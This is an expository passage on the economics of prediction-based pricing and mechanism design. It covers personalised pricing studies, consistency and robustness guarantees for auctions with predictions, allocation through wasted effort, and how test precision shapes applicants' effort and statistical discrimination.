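A prediction that raises revenue can leave buyers better or worse off. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) consider every way of giving a seller information about buyers, with the seller charging each resulting group its most profitable price. They show that the information can produce any division of the gains that meets three conditions: buyers get at least zero, the seller gets at least the revenue from the best single price, and together they get no more than the value of all worthwhile sales. In the uniform example, the buyer gets 1/8 without a prediction. With one, the buyer can get anything from 0 to 1/4 and the seller anything from 1/4 to 1/2, provided that the total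 is at most 1/2.

A small market shows how the extremes arise. Eighteen buyers value a product that costs nothing to make, six at 1, six at 2 and six at 3. The best single price is 2, which earns 24 and leaves the buyers with 6. Now divide them into three groups:

| Group | Buyers with value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Equally profitable prices | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
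| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Revenue is 24 either way. If the seller picks the lowest of the equally profitable prices in each group, everyone buys and the buyers' gain doubles to 12, but if the seller picks the highest, the buyers get nothing. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) describes the choice between these outcomes as tie-breaking. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects a side claim in the original paper about replacing random prices with fixed ones, but confirms that almost every division remains possible when each group faces one fixed price.

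The theorem covers all possible groupings, and somebody would have to design group A with care to help its buyers. A seller's own tool has no such purpose. Under hallucination, with uniform values and the best one-buyer rule, more accurate predictions help the seller and hurt the buyer throughout:

| Probability of hallucination | Revenue | Buyer's average gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
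| 0.8 | 0.270 | 0.109 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.063 | 0.404 |
| 0.2 | 0.435 | 0.030 | 0.464 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

At h = 0.8, about three-quarters of the seller's extra revenue comes from the buyer, and the rest is new value. Welfare rises only slightly because the new prices enable some sales but prevent others. About 7.5% of buyers would refuse a price of 1/2 but can now buy the item for less. Another 4.4% would have paid 1/2 but now refuse because a hallucination has raised their price above their value.

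The always-correct high-or-low label discussed earlier raised the buyer's gain instead, so the kind of information the seller gets can matter more to buyers than the amount.

The pattern reverses if the seller always charges the predicted value and the tool is bad enough. The buyer's average gain under this pricing is h/6, which is more than 1/8 when h is above 0.75. Above that level, the seller's mistake of trusting every prediction benefits buyers but lowers both revenue and welfare.

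Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, studies what an outsider can infer without knowing how values are distributed. If values cannot exceed v̄ and the seller's profit is π, buyers gain at most π ln(v̄/π). For a profit of 1/4 and a highest value of 1, that is about 0.35, well above the 1/4 possible when values are uniform. A regulator who knows only the seller's profit can therefore infer little about how buyers are doing.

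### Evidence from real prices

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports experiments with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that charged employers $99 a month. Dubé and Misra first offered new customers randomly chosen prices and trained a model to predict each customer's response to price from features such as company type and the benefits offered to staff. They then tested the model on more new customers. Revenue per potential customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personalised prices. They estimated an 87% probability that personalised prices raised more revenue than the single $249 price, and were more certain of the gain from moving from $99 to $249.

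They used the model to estimate the effects of the most profitable single price and the most profitable personalised prices. The best single price was $327, which raised expected profit by 55% over the original $99. Personalising prices added a further 19%, but it lowered customers' average gain by 25% compared with the single price, from about $95 to $71. This loss exceeded the firm's extra profit. Even so, 63% of customers would have paid less than $327 under personalised pricing. The losses fell on a minority with a high willingness to pay, who tended to be larger companies with full-time jobs and generous benefits.

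In practice ZipRecruiter capped personalised prices at $499. With the cap, customers' gain was only 2% lower than at a single price of $327, and profit was still more than 8% higher. But compared with $249, the single price ZipRecruiter actually charged, capped personalised prices lowered customers' gain by 11%.

Restricting the data did not reliably protect customers. Dubé and Misra simulated 62 combinations of features the firm might use, and every one left customers worse off than the best single price did. Some of the smaller sets of features were also worse for customers than the full set. Removing features can take away discounts as well as surcharges, as the theory of Bergemann and colleagues would suggest.

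In simulations of taxi fares in Prague, personalised pricing split customers in a similar way but had a different effect on welfare. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises research by Buchholz, Doval and colleagues on Liftago, a platform where drivers bid for each trip. From 1.9 million requests, they estimated how much each rider cared about price and waiting time, and simulated other ways of setting fares. Compared with a fare that ignored riders' preferences, personalised fares raised the platform's profit by about 8%, drivers' profit by 13% and total welfare by about 5%. Riders as a whole lost 2 to 3%, though 62.5% gained. Those least sensitive to price and waiting lost about half their gain from using the service.

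Letting the platform set fares had a much larger effect than personalising them. Replacing the drivers' auction with a uniform fare nearly tripled the platform's profit, cut riders' gain by a third and reduced the share of requests that ended in a trip from 62.6% to 47.1%. At ZipRecruiter too, the initial move towards a higher single price brought in more than personalisation did. Researchers who compared personalised prices only with the old ones would mistake the effects of market power for effects of the predictions.

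Both studies estimate buyers' gains from a model of demand, since nobody observes the most a buyer would have paid. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) offers a check that relies less on such models. It derives formulas for the largest and smallest changes in buyers' gains consistent with the observed market data. The range between them may include both gains and losses.

Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reports that the New York City Council moved in November to ban prices based on shoppers' personal data. In the uniform example with h = 0.8, the buyer would gain 0.016 from such a ban, the seller would lose 0.020 and welfare would fall by 0.005. At Liftago, the simulations suggest that a ban would help riders slightly on average but hurt most of them.

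Milder rules also have drawbacks. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) studies a seller who knows every buyer's value but must obey a non-discrimination rule. Buyers with mid-range values keep some of their gain, but the seller takes the entire gain from those with the highest values and stops serving some with low values. Liftago could instead charge everyone more for a faster pickup, without using personal data. In the simulations, this captured at least two-thirds of the extra profit from personalising fares by riders' attitudes to waiting, and left riders slightly better off than a uniform fare did.

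## Protecting the outcome when the error rate is unknown

The minimax-regret price protects a seller who does not know how often a tool hallucinates, but it relies on the assumptions that every error is a hallucination and that the seller knows how buyers' values are distributed. Learning-augmented mechanism design, a branch of computer science, requires neither assumption. Researchers in this field judge a mechanism by its consistency and robustness, two guarantees that must hold in every possible case.

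### Two guarantees

Let v be the agents' true types and B(v) a benchmark, such as the highest value any buyer has. For a seller who wants revenue:

- A mechanism is c-consistent if its expected revenue is at least c × B(v) for every v, provided that the prediction is correct.
- It is r-robust if its expected revenue is at least r × B(v) for every v and every prediction, however wrong.

The averages are only over the mechanism's own random choices. Both c and r lie between 0 and 1. (Some papers report the inverse, so that 1 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. All the figures below are shares.)

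Suppose a single buyer's value lies between 1 and 100, and a tool predicts that it is 10. A price of 10 earns the buyer's full value if the prediction is right and nothing if the value is 9.9. Without a prediction, the best guaranteed share of the buyer's value comes from a random price. The seller charges 1 with probability 1/(1 + ln 100), or about 0.178, and otherwise draws a price p between 1 and 100 with probability density proportional to 1/p. Because price times density is constant, each extra unit of value adds the same amount to expected revenue, and the seller earns on average 17.8% of the buyer's value, whatever it is.

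The seller can also toss a coin between the two methods. The table gives average revenue.

| Rule | Value 10 (prediction correct) | Value 9.9 | Value 100 | Guaranteed share if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Random price | 1.8 | 1.8 | 17.8 | 17.8% |
| Coin toss between them | 5.9 | 0.9 | 13.9 | 8.9% |
| Best rule with the same guarantee | 7.8 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 8.9% |

The last row follows from a theorem of Caragiannis and Kalantzis. For values between 1 and H and a predicted highest value u, they show that an auction that treats bidders alike and sells only to the highest bidder can achieve c and r, with r no larger than c, if and only if

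c + r × ln(max{u, Hr/c}) ≤ 1.

In the example, the best rule charges 10 about 69% of the time and never charges a price between 10 and 88. A buyer with a value of 50 already pays 10 often enough to meet the 8.9% guarantee, so the seller can move probability from the prices in between to the predicted price. The formula also shows that when u is above 1, perfect consistency (c = 1) leaves no robustness (r = 0).

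These guarantees hold only on average. If the buyer's value is 9.9, the best rule still fails to sell about 70% of the time, which matters to someone with a single item to sell.

### From fixed reserves to random prices

The two terms come from research on online algorithms, which must make decisions before receiving all their input. In 2022 two groups independently applied them to problems with strategic agents. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, in *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, studied where to put a public facility when people may misreport where they live. Xu and Lu studied auctions, scheduling and other problems.

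Strategic behaviour makes protection harder. An online algorithm can switch to a safe method once a prediction looks wrong, but Xu and Lu point out that an agent who would do better under the safe method could lie to make the prediction look wrong.

Xu and Lu's auction for one item uses no randomness. It gives the bidder with the highest prediction a reserve price somewhat below that prediction, and gives the others lower reserves. If the top prediction is 10 and the seller wants to tolerate errors of up to a factor of 1.25, the reserve is 8. The seller then earns at least 80% of the highest value when the predictions are correct, and at least 64% when all of them are within that factor. The guarantee drops sharply when errors exceed the factor, and Xu and Lu prove that this happens in every truthful auction without randomness. With values up to 100, an auction that guarantees 80% under correct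 predictions can guarantee at most about 1.25% once errors slightly exceed the tolerated factor.

Random prices can remove the cliff, and later work covers harder settings. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2023) studies the sale of one item to bidders who arrive and leave over time and may lie about both their arrival time and their value. The seller first watches some bidders leave, then offers the item at the predicted highest value, and finally offers it at the highest value seen so far. If the middle phase covers a share α of the bidders, the auction earns at least α of the highest value when the prediction is right, and at least (1 − α²)/4 of the second-highest value when it is wrong. At α = 1/2, the guarantee for a wrong prediction is 18.75%. It would be only 12.5% if the seller tossed a coin to decide between trusting the prediction and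 running the best known auction that doesn't use one.

The 18.75% cannot be compared directly with the 8.9% in the one-buyer example, because the second-highest value may be a tiny fraction of the highest. Papers in this field often choose a weaker benchmark for robustness than for consistency, because no mechanism can guarantee a constant share of the stronger one.

### Every value or just a price

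A seller with unlimited copies of a product, such as a software company, could use a prediction of each buyer's value or a single prediction of the best price. Lu, Wan and Zhang (2023), in *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions*, show that predictions of each buyer's value allow an auction to have both perfect consistency and constant robustness. Their auction collects every buyer's full value when every prediction is right (perfect consistency). When predictions are wrong, it still earns at least 1/4.42, or 23%, of the best revenue from a single price that at least two buyers accept (constant robustness). An auction that ignores predictions can guarantee 41% of that benchmark. Lu and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent auction must have a lower guarantee, of at most a third.

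Their method gives buyers no reason to lie to discredit a prediction, because a buyer's own bid doesn't affect which pricing rule applies to them. For each buyer, the auction checks only whether the other buyers' bids match the predictions. If they all do, the buyer's price is their predicted value. If any do not, the buyer gets the price from an auction without predictions.

The auction's main method may earn little when exactly one prediction is wrong, because that buyer faces one rule and everyone else faces the other. Charging everyone their predicted value would still earn at least half the benchmark in this case, since the benchmark includes two or more buyers and at most one of them has a wrong prediction. The auction therefore randomises between the two methods. Charging predicted values about 45% of the time gives the same 23% guarantee whether one prediction is wrong or several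 are.

*Auctions with Price Predictions* proves that, with many buyers, any truthful auction that uses only a price prediction must satisfy c + 2.42r ≤ 1, where c is consistency and r is robustness. Perfect consistency therefore leaves no robustness. The seller does best by posting the predicted price with probability c and otherwise running the best auction without predictions. With c = 1/2, robustness is 21%, so both guarantees are weaker than with a full set of value predictions.

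For example, suppose a market has ten buyers, the tool predicts a best price of 100, and nine buyers bid 1. If the tenth buyer's value is 100, the prediction is right, and perfect consistency requires revenue of 100. The other nine can pay at most 9 in total, so the seller needs an average of at least 91 from the tenth. The seller can therefore offer that buyer a price of 1 or less at most about 9% of the time. The tool does not identify the valuable buyer, so the same limit applies to all ten. If all ten have a value of 1, the seller earns at most about 0.9 instead of 10. If the predicted price were 10,000 and all ten values were still 1, the seller would earn less than 0.01.

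The price paper also finds that tolerating small errors leaves less room for the other two guarantees. A seller who wants to keep 40% of the best single-price revenue even if the prediction is up to 10% too high must add 0.4 × ln 1.1, or 0.038, to the left side of the inequality. This lowers robustness only from 24.8% to 23.2%, a small loss like that from the discount for noisy predictions.

### Predictions about complicated types

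In a sale of many radio licences, a firm's type includes its value for every combination it might win, and no tool is likely to predict all of these values. Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023), in *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, let the prediction be any statement about a type, such as "this firm values these two licences at 12 or more together". They aim for high welfare and high revenue from the same mechanism.

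Balcan and colleagues start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to many items. It chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each agent for the loss their presence imposes on the others. For each agent, Balcan and colleagues find the weakest type, the one that fits the prediction and adds the least to total value. They then raise the agent's payment as if the agent were known to be at least that strong. If the prediction is true, the outcome is still efficient and the seller earns more.

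With one item, this amounts to a personal reserve price. Suppose Ben bids 5 and the tool predicts that Ann's value is at least 12. In an ordinary second-price auction, Ann would pay 5. Trusting the prediction would raise her price to 12, but if her value is only 11, the item goes unsold. Balcan and colleagues instead subtract a random discount from the 12. In one version, the discount is equally likely to be 7, 3.5, 1.75 or 0.875, which gives prices between 5 and about 11.1.

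| Rule | Revenue if Ann's value is 15 | Revenue if it is 11 | Chance of a sale if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Trust the prediction | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Coin toss between them | 8.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Random discount | 8.7 | 5.9 | 75% |

The random discount beats the coin toss in every column. Balcan and colleagues consider high consistency and robustness easy to obtain. They criticise the coin toss because its revenue drops sharply when a prediction is even slightly too high.

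Under this approach, the tool can be wrong about which licences a firm wants and still raise revenue, as long as it does not overstate how much the firm adds to total value. Predicting how competitive a large firm will be is much easier than predicting its bids on thousands of combinations of licences.

### When payment is wasted effort

Many public agencies cannot charge money for scarce places. They may instead use waiting times or paperwork to find out who wants a place most, although field evidence is needed to show whether such ordeals select the right people. The time and effort that applicants spend on them benefit nobody. Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis (2026), in *Knowing Who, Not How Much*, study an agency that wants to maximise the recipient's value minus this wasted time and effort.

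Suppose an agency has one place to give to one of ten people, and each person's value for it is the longest they would wait. One would wait 10 hours, another 9, and the other eight 1 hour each. If the place goes to whoever will wait longest, the winner must wait 9 hours and gains only 1. A free lottery gives an average gain of 2.7. The agency does best by requiring a wait of one hour and holding a lottery among the two people who would have waited longer, for an average gain of 8.5. Goldner and colleagues use the best lottery of this kind as their benchmark for robustness. Their benchmark for consistency is the highest value, here 10, which the agency could achieve only if it knew whom to choose.

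The gap between these benchmarks can be large. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so most people have low values and a few have high ones. Whatever wait the agency requires, the people willing to accept it would on average have waited one hour longer. The recipient therefore gains one hour on average, whether the agency uses a free lottery, a long queue or an auction in waiting time. But the highest value grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants. It averages 7.5 hours among 1,000 people and 14.4 among a million, so the agency achieves only 13% of the ideal in the first case and 7% in the second. Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, proved that no truthful mechanism can avoid a loss of this logarithmic order in the worst case.

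Goldner and colleagues prove that knowing the highest value exactly does not remove the barrier. Their proof caps the exponential values at half the logarithm of the number of applicants. With 10,000 applicants, the cap is 4.6 hours, and about 100 people have that value. A perfect tool would therefore predict a highest value of 4.6 hours, which the agency could have guessed. To find one of those 100 people, the agency would have to require a wait of nearly 4.6 hours, which would use up almost the whole gain. A free lottery remains the best method, with an average gain of 0.99 hours, or 21% of the highest value.

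A seller who wants revenue could use the same prediction to collect the full value by posting a price of 4.6. The seller does not care which of the 100 buys, and the payment that identifies the buyer is revenue for the seller but a loss the agency is trying to avoid. Even a correct list of everyone's values, without names, would not be enough to guarantee the agency a constant share of the ideal. Goldner and colleagues credit this result to Qiao and Valiant's *Online Pen Testing* (2023).

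Knowing who has the highest value helps because the agency can give that person the place without requiring a wait. The tool only has to flag that applicant on arrival, not estimate anyone's value. If it is wrong, the place may go to someone who barely wants it, so the agency needs a fallback.

Goldner and colleagues design one without lotteries or coin tosses, on the grounds that people dislike random allocation. Applicants arrive in random order, and the agency must decide about each on the spot:

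1. It asks the first 18% of applicants for their values but serves none of them.
2. Until half the applicants have arrived, it offers the place for a wait equal to the highest value reported in the first phase. For part or nearly all of this phase, it also gives the place free to an applicant the tool identifies.
3. If the place is still available, it offers it to the remaining applicants for the wait that would have been best in a lottery among the first half.

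The second phase works well when one applicant's value is far above the others', and the third when many applicants have similar values.

Without the tool, this mechanism guarantees 1/(625e), or about 1/1,700, of the gain from the best lottery. With the tool and the longest possible window, it guarantees about 18% of the highest value if the tool is right and about 1/2,500 of the best lottery's gain if it is wrong. Following the tool with probability 18%, and otherwise using the mechanism without it, would guarantee slightly more when the tool is wrong, about 1/2,100 of that gain.

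Floors this low offer an agency almost no practical protection. If the best lottery would leave the recipient 100 hours better off, a floor of 1/1,700 guarantees about three and a half minutes. A free lottery among n applicants always achieves at least 1/n of the highest value, so with fewer than about 1,700 applicants, its proved floor is higher than the three-phase mechanism's. The theorem adds a floor that does not fall as the number of applicants grows.

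The constants are also a poor guide to typical performance. Goldner and colleagues did not try to optimise them, and counted only a few favourable orders of arrival in their proof. With exponential values and a large pool, the three-phase mechanism finds a taker more than 90% of the time even without the tool, and that person gains an hour on average. The mechanism's average gain is therefore above 0.9 hours, and no truthful mechanism could average more than 1. An agency choosing between methods would learn more from simulating them on its own past applicants than from comparing the constants.

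### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

A Bayesian designer, who works with probabilities, would object to this approach because guarding against every conceivable error means giving up revenue in likely cases to protect against unlikely ones. Researchers in the field partly agree. Balkanski and colleagues say worst-case analysis often leads to overly pessimistic conclusions, and Lu and colleagues call the basic framework too extreme because its consistency guarantee applies only to perfect predictions.

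The one-buyer example shows how much revenue the protection can cost. When the prediction of 10 is correct, the protected rule earns 7.8, while charging 10 earns 10. When the buyer's value is below 10, the protected rule earns at most 0.9, while charging 10 earns nothing. When the value is above 10, the protected rule earns less than charging 10 would. Charging 10 therefore earns more on average whenever the prediction is exactly right more than about 29% of the time, regardless of how the errors are distributed.

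Designers rarely know the error rate, because measuring it requires agents' true types, which a seller who posts prices never observes. A Bayesian seller also needs a distribution of values, which may be unavailable for an unusual item. Balcan and colleagues make no assumption about accuracy, but they leave open how best to tune their mechanism when the designer has some idea of the likely errors.

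A designer may know the distribution of values without knowing how reliable the tool is. *Mechanisms for Selling an Item Among a Strategic Bidder and a Profiled Agent* (Caragiannis and Kalantzis, 2025) studies this case with two potential buyers, one who bids and one whose value the seller can only predict. If values have a monotone hazard rate, as uniform and exponential values do, one mechanism earns the maximum when the prediction is right and at least 1/(4e), or 9%, of that maximum when it is wrong. Ignoring the prediction guarantees 1/e, or 37%. Knowing the distribution thus allows some robustness alongside perfect consistency, a combination that was impossible in the one-buyer example. Without the hazard-rate condition, some distributions allow no constant guarantee.

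Partial knowledge of the error rate can also be enough to make the choice. The seller in the one-buyer example only needs to know that the tool is right more than 29% of the time. If truthful bids in earlier auctions showed that 12 of the tool's last 20 predictions were exactly right, the seller would be justified in charging 10, provided that the next buyer resembles the previous ones.

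## Choosing how precise a test should be when applicants respond to it

So far we have treated a prediction's accuracy as fixed, but designers can often choose it. An employer can lengthen a coding test, a university can require exam scores or make them optional, and a lender can buy a better model. If applicants do not react, Blackwell's theorem implies that more accuracy never makes the designer worse off. But applicants prepare for tests, and they prepare harder when preparation more reliably helps them pass. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, show that a yes/no test can be so precise that the designer would do better with a less precise one. Their result concerns effort that helps people pass without making them more suitable, such as drilling standard puzzles for a programming interview.

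### A small example

Suppose half of all applicants are good and always prepare. The rest are bad, and their cost of preparing is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Approval is worth 1 to any applicant. Applicants pass with probability p if they prepare and 1 − p if they don't. The test's precision, p, ranges from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1. The designer gains 1 from approving a good applicant, loses 1 from approving a bad one, and approves everyone who passes.

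Preparing raises the chance of passing by 2p − 1, so bad applicants prepare if their cost is below 2p − 1, and a share 2p − 1 of them do. For each pair of one good and one bad applicant, the designer's payoff is

p − [(2p − 1)p + (2 − 2p)(1 − p)] = −4p² + 6p − 2.

| Precision (p) | Bad applicants who prepare | Good applicants approved | Bad applicants approved | Designer's payoff | Payoff if bad applicants never prepared | Applicants' gain |
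|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 60% | 44% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

(The last column adds up the pair's chances of approval and subtracts the bad applicant's average preparation cost. It leaves out the good applicant's cost, which never changes.)

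A perfect test gives this designer no higher payoff than a coin toss, because everybody prepares and passes. The designer's payoff is (2p − 1) × (2 − 2p), where the first factor is the effect of preparing on the chance of passing and the second is the share of bad applicants who do not prepare. A more precise test raises the first factor but lowers the second.

### Why the loss dominates only at high precision

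The example illustrates the paper's logic, but Si and Zhou's model is different. Applicants have types θ spread over a range, and each chooses effort e at a cost of e/θ, so the same effort costs higher types less. The designer sees a score s = e + ε/ρ, where ε is random error and ρ is the precision of the test, and approves applicants who score above a pass mark. The designer gains from approving types above a threshold, loses from approving the rest, and would not gain on average from approving everyone.

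Extra effort matters most when an applicant is close to the pass mark, so applicants either make no effort or make enough to be likely to clear it. When precision is high, there is always an equilibrium in which no applicant makes an effort and the designer rejects everyone. There is also an equilibrium that is better for both sides, in which all the good applicants and the best of the bad ones make an effort. Si and Zhou study how precision affects this second equilibrium.

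The direct effect of a more precise test is that applicants are less likely to pass without effort and less likely to fail if they make one. The first change helps the designer, and the second also helps as long as few of the applicants making an effort are bad. The strategic effect is that more bad applicants try, because effort is rewarded more reliably.

At the lowest precision at which anyone tries, the bad applicants who are only just persuaded to try are almost good enough, so approving them does the designer little harm. At high precision, luck plays so little part that reducing it further gains little. But each applicant newly persuaded to try is clearly unsuitable, and goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. In the small example, the direct gain from a slight rise in p, per unit of p, is 2 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.75 and 0 at p = 1. The strategic loss at the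 same points is 0, 1 and 2.

Si and Zhou illustrate the model with types uniform between 5 and 15 and a designer who gains θ − 11 from approving type θ. A designer who could see types would approve those above 11 and get 0.8 per applicant. If the test's errors follow a two-sided exponential distribution, their equilibrium conditions imply that the designer can get at most about 0.46. Reaching that maximum takes a very noisy test, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 and a pass mark of about 4.8. Halving the noise lowers the payoff to about 0.33, and the payoff approaches 0.28 as the noise vanishes. In that limit, every type above 7.8 makes the effort, and about 45% of the people approved have types below 11.

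Applicants gain on average from the same change. In this illustration, the approval rate rises from about 44% at the designer's preferred precision to 72% as the noise vanishes, and the average gain after effort costs rises from 0.15 to 0.21. Si and Zhou prove that the approval rate and the average gain both rise with precision once precision is high enough. The result for the average gain also requires a mild condition on the noise. Higher types gain because they rarely fail by accident, but the lowest types are worse off because they can no longer pass through luck.

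Moving from the designer's preferred precision to a perfect test can raise or lower welfare, depending on how the applicants' gain compares with the designer's loss. If welfare is the sum of the two sides' payoffs, it rises from 1.38 to 1.5 in the small example but falls from about 0.61 to 0.49 in the illustration with uniform types.

### Committing to a pass mark

The designer's problem arises partly because they set the pass mark after applicants have made their effort. In the uniform illustration, if the test were nearly perfect and the mark were 11, only types above 11 would find it worthwhile to pass, and the designer would earn close to 0.8. But almost anyone who scored just below 11 would be a good applicant who had been slightly unlucky, so the designer would want to approve them too. Applicants foresee this leniency, and the equilibrium mark is 7.8.

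Si and Zhou prove that a designer who can commit to a mark in advance chooses a higher one. This higher mark keeps out all the bad applicants who might have tried, along with some good ones. A more precise test then encourages only good applicants to make the effort, so the designer always benefits from greater precision.

In the small example, the designer can get a similar result by approving only half of the people who pass a perfect test. Preparing then raises the chance of approval by 0.5, so half of the bad applicants prepare, and the payoff is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, as high as at p = 0.75. But two-thirds of those who pass are good, so once the results are in, the designer would rather approve them all.

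Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this. Whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the designer can do even better by abandoning the randomised rule after applicants have responded. They also point out that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical records.

Randomness can nevertheless save qualified applicants from wasted effort. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, people with scores of 50 or more are qualified, and raising a score by one point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A cut-off of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because a person at 49 could reach it only through effort equal to the full value of acceptance. But qualified people at 50 and 51 must put in effort equal to two-thirds and one-third of that value to be accepted.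 If the designer instead accepts people at 49 with probability 1/3, people at 50 with probability 2/3, and everyone at 51 or above, nobody gains by raising their score. With one person at each score, the designer makes two-thirds of an error on average, but applicants are spared effort equal in total to the value of one acceptance.

### Choosing a noisier test

Designers who cannot commit to a pass mark may still be able to commit to a less precise test. Si and Zhou find that this helps, though less than committing to the mark, and only if applicants can see that the test is noisy. If the designer chooses the precision in private, the most precise test available is always the best choice, because applicants cannot react to a choice they don't see. Applicants expect this and prepare for the most precise test. An employer who announces a relaxed interview but can still analyze the recording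 in detail therefore gains nothing from the announcement.

Braverman and Garg argue that it is easier to stop a designer from receiving certain information than to make the designer ignore it. They give an example in which a fixed cut-off classifies people more accurately with noisy scores than with exact ones. A university that stops collecting exam scores commits itself to not using them. Si and Zhou suggest that their theory may help explain why optional testing has spread, but they also cite research that attributes the spread to social pressure over admissions decisions.

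A fixed number of places can remove the commitment problem. If two applicants compete for one job, the employer has no pass mark to relax, and choosing the higher score is best both before and after seeing the results. Si and Zhou show that as the noise vanishes, this competition becomes an all-pay contest that the better applicant wins. The commitment problem therefore matters most where the number of approvals is flexible, as with many loans, grants and licences.

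Designers who monitor people over time face a similar problem. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models an investor who watches a start-up's performance reports and can withdraw when an opportunity arises. A start-up with poor prospects can pay to make its reports look like those of a good one. If opportunities to withdraw are frequent, the investor does better with reports of intermediate precision than with pure noise or almost perfect precision. Pure noise is uninformative, and when reports are almost perfectly precise, the poor start-up imitates the good one almost all the time, so the investor again learns nothing useful.

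If the investor can only rarely withdraw, a low-quality start-up has less to gain from imitating a good one, and very precise reports help the investor. Delays in the investor's decisions can therefore be useful. Ekmekci and colleagues also find that imitation is most intense when the investor is about to withdraw, so good results can be a poor reason to feel reassured. They mention Theranos and Luckin Coffee, which reported impressive figures not long before investors pulled out.

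### A case in which precision always helps

Si and Zhou contrast their main model with a case in which the reward is the market's estimate of the applicant's type, so the reward rises smoothly with the score. Types and the errors in the score both follow bell curves. An applicant of type θ has a natural effort level of θ, and any departure from it lowers the applicant's payoff by half the square of the departure.

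Everyone then exceeds their natural level by the same amount, k = ω²/(ω² + 1/ρ²), where ω² is the variance of types and 1/ρ² is the variance of the test's error. More precision raises k, so applicants waste more effort, but the market knows k and can subtract it from every score. If types have a variance of 1, reducing the error variance from 1 to 0.25 raises k from 0.5 to 0.8. The variance of the market's estimates also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so they separate people better. A designer who can use these finer distinctions always benefits from more precision.

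The difference is that nobody in this case switches from no effort to full effort. A lender who sets the size of each loan by score is closer to this case than one who only approves or refuses loans, but Si and Zhou conjecture that any rule with a few separate outcomes can cause the problem. In their simulations, the problem also persists when effort becomes steadily harder, and when applicants can choose only between full effort and none.

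### When preparation builds real skill

Applicants' strategic response to precision can also help the designer. If preparing turned the bad applicants in the small example into good ones, the designer's payoff would be 4p − 2, which rises steadily from 0 to 2 as p rises from 1/2 to 1.

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study investment of this kind. Workers qualify for a better job only if they have invested in a skill, and the cost of doing so varies from person to person. Employers cannot see who has the skill, so they rely on a test. A worker's return from the skill is the value of the job multiplied by how much the skill raises the chance of getting it. If the test cannot distinguish skilled workers from unskilled ones, that return is zero and nobody has a reason to invest.

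In one version, the test has three possible results: pass, which only qualified workers can get; fail, which only unqualified workers can get; and unclear. Suppose the job is worth 0.8 to workers, their costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the result is unclear for 50% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified ones. The employer loses 2.5 times as much from promoting an unqualified worker as it gains from promoting a qualified one. It should then promote workers with unclear results only if at least 71% of them are qualified.

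Two outcomes can sustain themselves:

- Cautious employers promote only those who pass. The skill raises a worker's chance of promotion from 0 to 50%, which is worth 0.4, so 40% of workers acquire it. Only 62.5% of workers with unclear results are then qualified, so caution is justified.
- Lenient employers also promote workers with unclear results. The skill raises the chance from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.64, so 64% acquire it. About 82% of workers with unclear results are then qualified, so leniency is justified.

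Employers could therefore be cautious with one group and lenient with another, and find their beliefs confirmed, even though the groups started out identical. A better test can break this pattern. If both rates of unclear results are halved, 60% of workers acquire the skill when employers are cautious, and 79% of those with unclear results are then qualified. Employers then have reason to become lenient, and the share of qualified workers rises to 72% in both groups.

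A more accurate test can reduce the share of qualified workers in a group when employers must promote both groups at the same rate. Suppose employers start out pessimistic about a group that makes up less than an eighth of the workforce. The most profitable way to comply is to promote some members of that group who fail the test, which weakens the group's incentive to acquire the skill. Coate and Loury call this patronising. Their formulas imply that the share of qualified workers in the group settles at 36% with the original test, below the 40% under cautious employers. With the better test it settles at 28%, because the other group's promotion rate rises and employers must promote even more members of the smaller group who fail.

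### Groups tested with different precision

Economists call this kind of unequal treatment statistical discrimination, because employers use group membership to interpret imperfect information. Coate and Loury distinguish two explanations. Edmund Phelps assumed that the available measures of productivity are noisier for minority workers. Kenneth Arrow showed that employers' beliefs can create a difference between groups even when the measures are equally good for both.

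Si and Zhou add to the first explanation that the designer can value applications more from the group it approves less often. Suppose the small example has two groups with the same mix of good and bad applicants, and the test has a precision of 0.9 for the first and 0.75 for the second. The designer approves 82% of applicants from the first group and 62.5% from the second. Yet each pair of applicants is worth 0.16 to the designer in the first group and 0.25 in the second, where fewer bad applicants prepare. A designer who could invite one more application would therefore want it from the second group.

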